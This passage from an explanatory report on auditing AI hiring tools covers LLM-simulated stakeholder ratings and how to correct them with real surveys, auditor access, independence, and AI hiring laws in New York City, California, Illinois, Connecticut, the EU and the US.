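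GPT-5.6-Terra also reproduced little of the effect of changing the question. People called 73% of shares acceptable, but when asked whether they would rather keep their share or swap it, they kept only 31%. The model's figures were 30% and 26%. An auditor who used the model to choose between the two questions would have expected them to give similar results.

Describing a model as a generous or selfish person rarely changed its judgements in a consistent way. This is a problem for any simulation that uses such descriptions to represent different people. Some human participants chose swaps that made them worse off but helped another pirate, which most of the models never did.

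An earlier study, *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025), seems at first to contradict the finding that models are stricter. Four models divided goods among other people and tolerated much more inequality than human participants did. Suppose one division gives two people goods they each value at 35, and another gives them goods they value at 45 and 65. The first is more equal, but both people are better off under the second. Human participants often chose the most equal division, while the models rarely did unless it also met another standard, such as envy-freeness.

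The two studies are compatible because "strict" can refer to different standards. Models in both studies gave a lot of weight to whether anyone would prefer another person's share, while people in the earlier study cared more about whether everyone ended up equally well off. A simulation could therefore overstate applicants' objections to one kind of unfairness and understate their objections to another. An auditor couldn't correct both errors by making every rating a little more lenient.

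The format of the question also mattered. When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were given a list of possible divisions instead of having to work one out, they consistently chose the equal one. These are older models, and their difficulty working out a division may have been partly arithmetic. Even so, an auditor should give simulated and real stakeholders questions in the same format.

*Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Binkyte, 2025) adapted a workplace fairness questionnaire so that AI agents could rate each other's courtesy and explanations from 1 to 5. In a simulated negotiation, one agent proposed to split resources 5:5, 6:4 or 7:3, in a respectful or dismissive tone, with or without a reason. Tone and the quality of the explanation significantly affected whether the other agent accepted, even when the split was the same.

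Because this design varies one feature at a time, an auditor could use it to compare drafts of a rejection email. Binkyte treats the ratings as a description of the agents' behaviour, though, and doesn't claim that the agents experience unfairness. The ratings can show that a model responds to a dismissive tone, but the auditor still has to ask applicants whether they feel respected.

### Correcting simulated ratings with real ones

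An auditor who has both simulated and real ratings can use the real ones to correct the simulation. Suppose the hiring company has 10,000 applicants and builds a simulated counterpart for each.

1. The simulated ratings of all 10,000 average 4.2.
2. The auditor surveys 200 applicants chosen at random and compares each real rating with the simulated rating for the same person. The real rating is 0.7 lower on average.
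3. The corrected estimate is 4.2 − 0.7 = 3.5.

In general:

corrected average = average simulated rating of everyone + average of (real rating − simulated rating) among the people surveyed

Sometimes this gives the same result as averaging the 200 real ratings. For example, both methods give 3.5 if the simulated ratings of those 200 people also average 4.2 and their real ratings average 3.5. But suppose the random sample happens to include more contented applicants than usual, so that its simulated ratings average 4.4 and its real ratings average 3.7. The correction still gives 3.5, because it adjusts for the unusual sample. This helps only if the people with higher simulated ratings also give higher real ratings.

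Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give the formula for the variance of the corrected average, which measures its uncertainty:

variance ≈ (variance of simulated ratings ÷ N) + (variance of the real-minus-simulated differences ÷ n)

Here N is the number of people simulated and n is the number surveyed. Simulating many people makes the first term very small, so the precision depends mostly on how much the differences vary. A simulation that is always 0.7 points too high would be easy to correct, but one that is 3 points too high for some applicants and 2 points too low for others is much less useful.

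If the simulated ratings are on the right scale, using them makes a survey of n respondents about as precise as a survey of n ÷ (1 − R²) respondents without them, where R² is the share of the variation in real ratings that the simulation predicts. The table assumes that real ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. The simulated ratings in the first and last rows have a standard deviation of 0.9.

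| How the simulated ratings relate to the real ones | 95% margin of error | Equivalent number of real respondents |
|---|---|---|
| They predict 36% of the variation | ±0.17 | 309 |
| They predict about 3% of the variation | ±0.20 | 206 |
| Every simulated applicant gives the same rating | ±0.21 | 200 |
| They vary but are unrelated to the real ratings | ±0.24 | 146 |

The simulation saves the auditor about 109 interviews in the first row and none in the third. In the last row, the auditor would have done better to ignore it. The auditor can avoid most of that loss by multiplying every simulated rating by a number between 0 and 1 before using the formula. The weaker the correlation between the simulated and real ratings, the smaller the number should be. At 0, the estimate is just the average of the real ratings.

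Real gains have been closer to those in the second row. Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 questions from two US surveys, using census data on more than 3 million people. Using the best language models was equivalent to adding 2.6% more respondents on health questions and 2.8% more on opinion questions. Ordinary statistical models trained on earlier surveys did better, at about 12% and 7.5%. In a survey of 200 people, a 2.8% gain is equivalent to adding fewer than six respondents.

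Using a language model is easier to justify when there are no earlier answers to learn from. GPT-5-mini predicted how people would rate their own health about as accurately as a statistical model trained on 1,000 real answers. An auditor with a new questionnaire and 200 respondents has no earlier answers to learn from, but opinions about fairness are probably harder to predict than self-rated health.

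Before using a language model, the auditor should try the information that the company already has, such as whether each applicant was rejected. In the experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk workers described earlier, failing lowered fairness ratings by about a point. If rejection has the same effect here, half of the applicants are rejected, and ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the outcome alone predicts about 11% of the variation in ratings. Using it to adjust the average rating would improve precision about as much as adding 25 respondents to a survey of 200.

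The correction also depends on who answers the survey. If the angriest applicants ignore it, the difference of 0.7 comes from people who are less angry than applicants overall, and the corrected average will be too high. If the auditor adjusts the simulation to fit the 200 answers and then uses the same answers to measure its error, the error will look smaller than it is.

Simulated ratings are hardest to correct for small groups. Suppose 20 of the 200 respondents are disabled, and their real ratings are 1.8 below their simulated ones. If the auditor applies the overall correction of 0.7, the estimate for disabled applicants will be 1.1 too high. The auditor could correct their ratings separately, but with only 20 people the margin of error would be about ±0.66 if the simulated ratings don't help predict the real ones. The groups that auditors most want to simulate are often those with the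 fewest real answers to correct the simulation. An auditor with a fixed budget can survey more people from these groups. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) describes a related method for deciding, before the survey starts, how to divide a fixed number of human answers among several questions.

Without any real answers, adding simulated ones shrinks the margin of error but doesn't correct the average. The 10,000 simulated ratings average 4.2, with a margin of error of about ±0.02, although the true average is near 3.5. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) proposes limiting the number of simulated answers according to how well they match human data, so that the margin of error accounts for the mismatch.

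### Piloting questions and reporting opinions

A simulation needs more validation when its errors would do more harm. Using simulated applicants to find confusing wording, missing answer options or concerns to add to an ethical matrix needs little validation, because a bad suggestion wastes only a few minutes. For example, if a simulated parent objects that the video interview takes place during the school run, the auditor can ask real parents whether this is a problem.

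Choosing which questions to include requires more evidence, because nobody will answer a question that the auditor drops. Bafna and colleagues' results support using a simulation to rank questions by their likely average answer, but not to identify questions on which people will disagree. Every simulated resident in their study answered "Never" when asked how often they cycled. An auditor who saw the same unanimity on a question about disability might wrongly cut it, so auditors should keep questions about a small group's known concerns regardless of the simulated answers.

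Gallup also sees a role for simulated answers in testing questionnaires and has promised never to present them as human responses. Deane (2026) takes a firmer position on published opinion in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, writing that real people answer Pew's surveys and that Pew doesn't use AI to create or model public opinion.

A claim such as "60% of rejected applicants consider the process fair" needs answers from real rejected applicants. Simulated answers can make that estimate a little more precise through the correction above. If there are no real answers, the auditor should leave the figure out, since none of the tests so far shows that a simulation can supply it reliably. An audit can report that "simulated applicants raised concerns about the video interview", as long as the company doesn't later quote this as what real applicants said.

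### Consent and objection

Even if simulations could predict people's answers almost perfectly, there would still be an objection to using them in place of the people affected. Asking people also gives them a chance to refuse, complain about the question or make demands. The Pew Research Center accepts that AI may in time imitate people's answers more accurately, but maintains that the point of polling is to ask real people.

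Consent is the clearest case. A surgeon who correctly predicts that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask, because the patient's agreement is what makes the operation permissible. In the same way, a company that predicts applicants would accept having their video interviews analysed still needs their permission.

Objections are also much easier to dismiss when a model produces them. Amsterdam's Participation Council opposed the city's welfare algorithm altogether. A simulated council might have written the same objection, but the city could have changed the prompt and rerun the simulation until the council agreed. Real members can speak to journalists, organise other people or refuse to cooperate. The organisation that wants a favourable answer also controls the simulation, so the simulation doesn't protect the people affected from that organisation.

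One reply is that ordinary surveys don't obtain consent from everyone they represent either. If 200 of 10,000 applicants answer a survey, the other 9,800 haven't authorised anyone to speak for them. We accept the survey because it provides good evidence about the whole group, so a simulation that provided equally good evidence should be acceptable for the same purpose. Some people, such as next year's applicants, can't be asked at all. Doctors face a similar problem when a patient is unconscious. They ask relatives what the patient would have wanted, and a careful guess is better than ignoring the patient's interests.

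Accurate simulations of stakeholders can provide evidence of their views, but the case for giving those simulations the stakeholders' authority is less convincing. If an auditor only wants to know how many applicants dislike video interviews, an accurate prediction is enough, whether or not anyone consented. But real survey respondents can raise something nobody had thought of, and they can answer for what they said. Doctors ask relatives what a patient would want because the patient can't speak, whereas most applicants can be asked by email.

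Simulated objections and simulated approval should therefore count differently. If simulated applicants object to the video interview, the auditor has a reason to ask real applicants about it, but simulated approval doesn't remove the need to ask, because real applicants haven't yet had the chance to object.

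## Reporting the result: access, independence and law

After testing the hiring company's system and surveying its applicants, the auditor can report only what they could establish with the access the company gave them. Readers also need to know whether the auditor was free to report a bad result.

### What each level of access supports

| What the auditor has | What it can show | A claim it cannot support |
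|---|---|---|
| Published results, such as an audit summary on a website | Whether the figures are complete and consistent | "These rates describe this employer's own applicants" |
| Queries: the auditor submits applications and sees the answers | Whether changing a detail changes the recommendation | "Men and women who apply advance at similar rates" |
| Decision records | How often each group advanced, by job and period | "The system would have treated these women the same if they had been men" |
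| The model and its documentation | How developers built and tested the system | "Applicants consider the process fair" |

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least query access. A vendor can grant it without revealing its code or training data, and the same test works on systems built in different ways. The auditor can also run the test before a company uses the system on real applicants. Cen and Alur add that evidence from queries can be firmly attributed to the system, whereas evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive.

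Invented applications can answer questions about cause, but a hiring audit usually needs decision records too. For example, more than a quarter of Black applicants' applications to pymetrics went to positions with adverse impact against them. Invented applications could not have revealed this, because it depended on who applied for which job.

The auditor can also use one kind of access to check another. Suppose the vendor lets the auditor query the system, but only a newer version than the one that made the recorded decisions. The auditor can resubmit 200 randomly chosen past applications and compare the answers with the records. If all 200 match, the auditor can be 95% confident that the two versions disagree on fewer than about 1.5% of such applications. A language model may answer the same application differently each time, so the auditor should compare the number of mismatches with the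 number between two runs of the same version.

Besides answering queries, some vendors could reveal the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer. If a name lowers the probability of "interview" from 90% to 80%, the recommendation may stay the same, but the auditor can see the effect. Cen and Alur think full access to everything behind a model is often unnecessary, but they accept that auditors can't tell from queries alone whether developers followed good practice. The documentation is the obvious place to check this.

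### Wording a finding

The claim that a tool is "free of bias" covers every group, job, version and criterion, and no audit tests them all. The claim is also false for nearly every real system by at least one criterion, because an imperfect tool can't satisfy all the main fairness criteria at once when base rates differ between groups.

A defensible finding is longer:

> Between 1 January and 30 June 2026, version 4.2 of the system recommended 412 of the 1,000 women and 480 of the 1,000 men who applied for warehouse jobs. The women's impact ratio, which is their recommendation rate divided by the men's, was 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.95). Another 150 applicants did not state their sex, and the system recommended 60 of them. Depending on the sex of these applicants, the ratio could be as low as 0.74 or as high as 1.01. We did not test for differences by race, age or disability,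 or check whether recommended applicants did the job well.

The version, dates and population matter because the result may not hold for a later version or a different job. Naming the impact ratio makes clear that the auditor compared selection rates, which don't show whether capable women and capable men face the same risk of rejection. The range of 0.74 to 1.01 covers every way the applicants whose sex is unknown could be divided between women and men.

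A pass or fail verdict depends on a presumption as well as the figures in the finding. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption that the other side has to disprove. Suppose the company and the auditor agree to judge the tool against a ratio of 0.8 and, for simplicity, ignore the 150 unknown applicants. If they presume the tool acceptable until the evidence shows a ratio below 0.8, it passes, because most of the confidence interval is above 0.8. If they presume it unacceptable until the evidence shows a ratio above 0.8, it fails, because the interval extends down to 0.78. With about 2,000 applicants of each sex and the same selection rates, the tool would pass under either presumption. The auditor should therefore choose the presumption before seeing the data and state it in the report.

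Findings about the system's self-description and about applicants' opinions need the same detail. For example, an auditor could write: "The system's stated rate was ten test points per year of experience. We measured a rate of five. Of 80 pairs in which the two rates favour different applicants, the system's choice matched its stated rate in 12." This is much more informative than "the system's explanations are partly accurate".

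For the survey, the report could state that the auditor invited all 900 rejected applicants, 180 replied, and 54 of those (30%) called the process fair. Depending on what the 720 who didn't reply think, the true share could be anywhere from 6% to 86%. Both extremes are unlikely, but to claim that 30% of all rejected applicants consider the process fair, the auditor would need evidence that the people who replied resemble those who didn't.

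### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Cen and Alur distinguish auditors by their relationship to the organisation being audited. An internal auditor works for the organisation, and an external auditor is an independent party that it hires. A third-party auditor is neither employed nor hired by it, and may be a regulator, a journalist or a non-profit group. ProPublica was a third party when it analysed COMPAS. Wilson and colleagues were external auditors, paid by pymetrics.

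External auditors usually get better access, but the client can influence the result, for example by limiting what they examine. Wilson and colleagues had agreed not to examine deployed models, where the later study found gaps. An audit report should therefore state who set the scope, who paid, whether the client could stop publication and what the auditor asked for but didn't get.

The audit report should also state whether the auditor checked the company's evidence or tested the system directly. Suppose the system recommends 500 of 1,000 men and 380 of 1,000 women, an impact ratio of 0.76, but the company's spreadsheet leaves out 100 of the rejected women, perhaps by accident. An auditor who only recalculates the company's figures will correctly divide 380/900 by 500/1,000, get 0.84, and not notice the missing records.

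Direct testing would probably expose the problem. The missing women's applications make up 5% of the 2,000, so if the auditor draws 60 at random from the original files and looks for each one in the spreadsheet, there is a 95% chance that at least one will be missing. The auditor can then resubmit some applications to confirm that the recorded recommendations came from the system.

California wrote several safeguards for independence into two laws that the governor signed on 9 September 2026. Under the first, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an AI auditor may not:

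- have a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though reasonable payment for the audit doesn't count as one
- evaluate a system or process that it materially helped to design or run
- assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

Individual auditors cannot seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred them from accepting one for 12 months afterwards. Without that ban, an auditor who hopes to work for the company can stay on good terms with it during the audit and apply the day after the audit ends.

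Under the companion law, SB 813, the state will designate auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks as "independent verification organizations". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) allows these organisations to accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, provided no part of the payment depends on the result.

That rule stops a company from paying for a pass, but the company can still hire someone else next year, which gives an auditor who wants repeat business a reason to be lenient. A regulator could remove this incentive by assigning auditors from a register and paying them out of a common fee. Companies would lose their choice of auditor and might get one who doesn't know their software, but that seems a reasonable trade-off for decisions about people's livelihoods.

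### Null compliance in New York City

Local Law 144, which requires employers to publish yearly audits of automated hiring tools, gives the best evidence of what happens when employers hire their own auditors. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators examined 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices telling applicants about an automated tool from 13 (3%).

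Nobody outside the employers can know whether 95% of them broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. The recruiters at the hiring company nearly always follow the system's recommendations, yet the company could claim to be exempt by saying that its policy gives equal weight to their own reading of the CV.

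An investigator who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". The employer may use no such tool, may have decided the law doesn't apply, or may have completed an audit and kept the results private. The city keeps no central collection of audits, so the investigators could also have missed some.

Employers have a reason not to publish their audits. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year by the study's calculation, although the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job advertisement. A discrimination case can cost much more, and a published audit could help someone bring one. No federal body has offered employers protection from liability based on audits they publish under a local law.

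This may also explain why nearly all the audits that the students found reported ratios above 0.8. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and 40 of them have a low ratio. If 5% of those 40 publish their audits and 20% of the other 60 do, the public will see 14 audits, two of them with a low ratio. Low ratios would appear in 14% of published audits but 40% of all audits. Published audits therefore can't show how common adverse impact is among the city's employers, even if every auditor worked carefully.

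Hiring an auditor doesn't guarantee access to the tool either. Most employers lease their software, and according to the study, typically neither the employer nor its auditor has direct access to the vendor's training data or the workings of the model. The city can regulate employers within its borders but not vendors based elsewhere.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025. The department relied mainly on complaints from the public, but DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State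 Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation.

The department received very few complaints and told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The low number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance, because calls were misrouted and a rejected applicant can't know that a tool screened her unless the employer tells her.

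The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same group and identified 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. These violations were unproven, and one company could account for several of them. The department had not used its own formal procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, and according to DLA Piper, the Comptroller gave this as the reason for the difference.

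All 32 companies had published an audit, so neither review covered employers that had posted nothing. Both reviews also examined only the published audits, not the tools themselves. A careful reviewer may notice from a summary that the auditor used random scores, but can't tell whether the underlying records left out some of the rejected women.

According to Timko and Schmidt, the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints, check whether companies renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to study why complaints are rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. *Null Compliance* describes the department as lacking the power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded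 that the department has this power under the law and rarely uses it. If the Comptroller is right, the department could start looking for silent employers without a new law.

The department has since become more assertive. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and an early focus that includes algorithmic decision-making. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. But much of the new activity concerns prices and subscriptions, and the extra staff will do little for job applicants unless some are assigned to examine employers that have posted nothing.

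### What the law requires in December 2026

Few laws require a fairness audit, and those that regulate auditing or AI in hiring ask for different things.

| Law | Status | What an audit must show |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | Selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex and race, with no pass mark |
| California, AB 1405 | Auditors must register from January 2029 | Scope, results, deficiencies and limitations, if a company has a covered audit |
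| California, SB 813 | State to publish criteria for verification organisations by January 2028 | Nothing, because no company has to have an audit |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | In force since January 2026 | Nothing, but AI in employment must not have a discriminatory effect |
| Connecticut, SB5 | Hiring rules from October 2027 | Nothing, but employers must disclose their use of AI |
| EU, AI Act | High-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | That a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements |
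| US, Title VII | In force | Nothing, though a court may consider an audit as evidence |

AB 1405 comes closest to requiring the kind of wording recommended above. A registered auditor's report must describe anything within the audit's scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access. The auditor must also keep the documentation behind the results for at least ten years. But the report goes to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

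The law also defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Without testing the screening tool, an auditor could confirm that the hiring company calculates its impact ratios every quarter and has a procedure for responding to low ones. Those findings would be useful, but they wouldn't be evidence that women and men advance at similar rates.

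SB 813 gives companies a reason to volunteer for audits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is relevant to the case but not conclusive. An early version of the bill would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the person suing showed otherwise. The final version is better for job applicants, because a company can't use an audit of hiring for one job in 2028 to block a complaint about another job in 2030.

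Cunningham and Witt (2026) describe the Illinois and Connecticut laws in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*. Illinois makes it a civil rights violation to use AI in covered employment decisions if the effect is to discriminate against a protected group, and it prohibits using zip codes as a stand-in for group membership. The law doesn't require an audit, but employers have a practical need for one because they can't easily find out whether a tool has such an effect without measuring group outcomes. In Connecticut, courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in a discrimination claim, but using an automated tool is not a defence.

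The EU's AI Act requires a broader assessment. According to Cen and Alur, its conformity assessments cover matters such as safety, data, transparency and human oversight, and the system's provider or an outside body carries them out before the system goes on the market and again after any substantial modification. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment which took effect in July 2026 postponed the requirements to December 2027 for recruitment tools and to a later date for AI built into regulated products. The Act sets no minimum impact ratio, so a tool could pass an assessment and still have a ratio below 0.8 at a particular employer.

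US federal policy is moving in the opposite direction from Illinois. The Office of Legal Counsel has issued an opinion against the EEOC's guidelines, and the EEOC plans to rescind part of them. Private lawsuits continue. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes *Mobley v. Workday*, which tests whether vendors can face discrimination claims, and *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, which tests whether scoring applicants brings a vendor under federal rules on consumer reports.

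An employer that hires both in Illinois and in states without such a law therefore needs impact ratios for each job, which are relevant to the Illinois standard, and a matched-input test, which matters under any reading of Title VII. The auditor should report both results, even if one is awkward for the client, and say which law each is relevant to.
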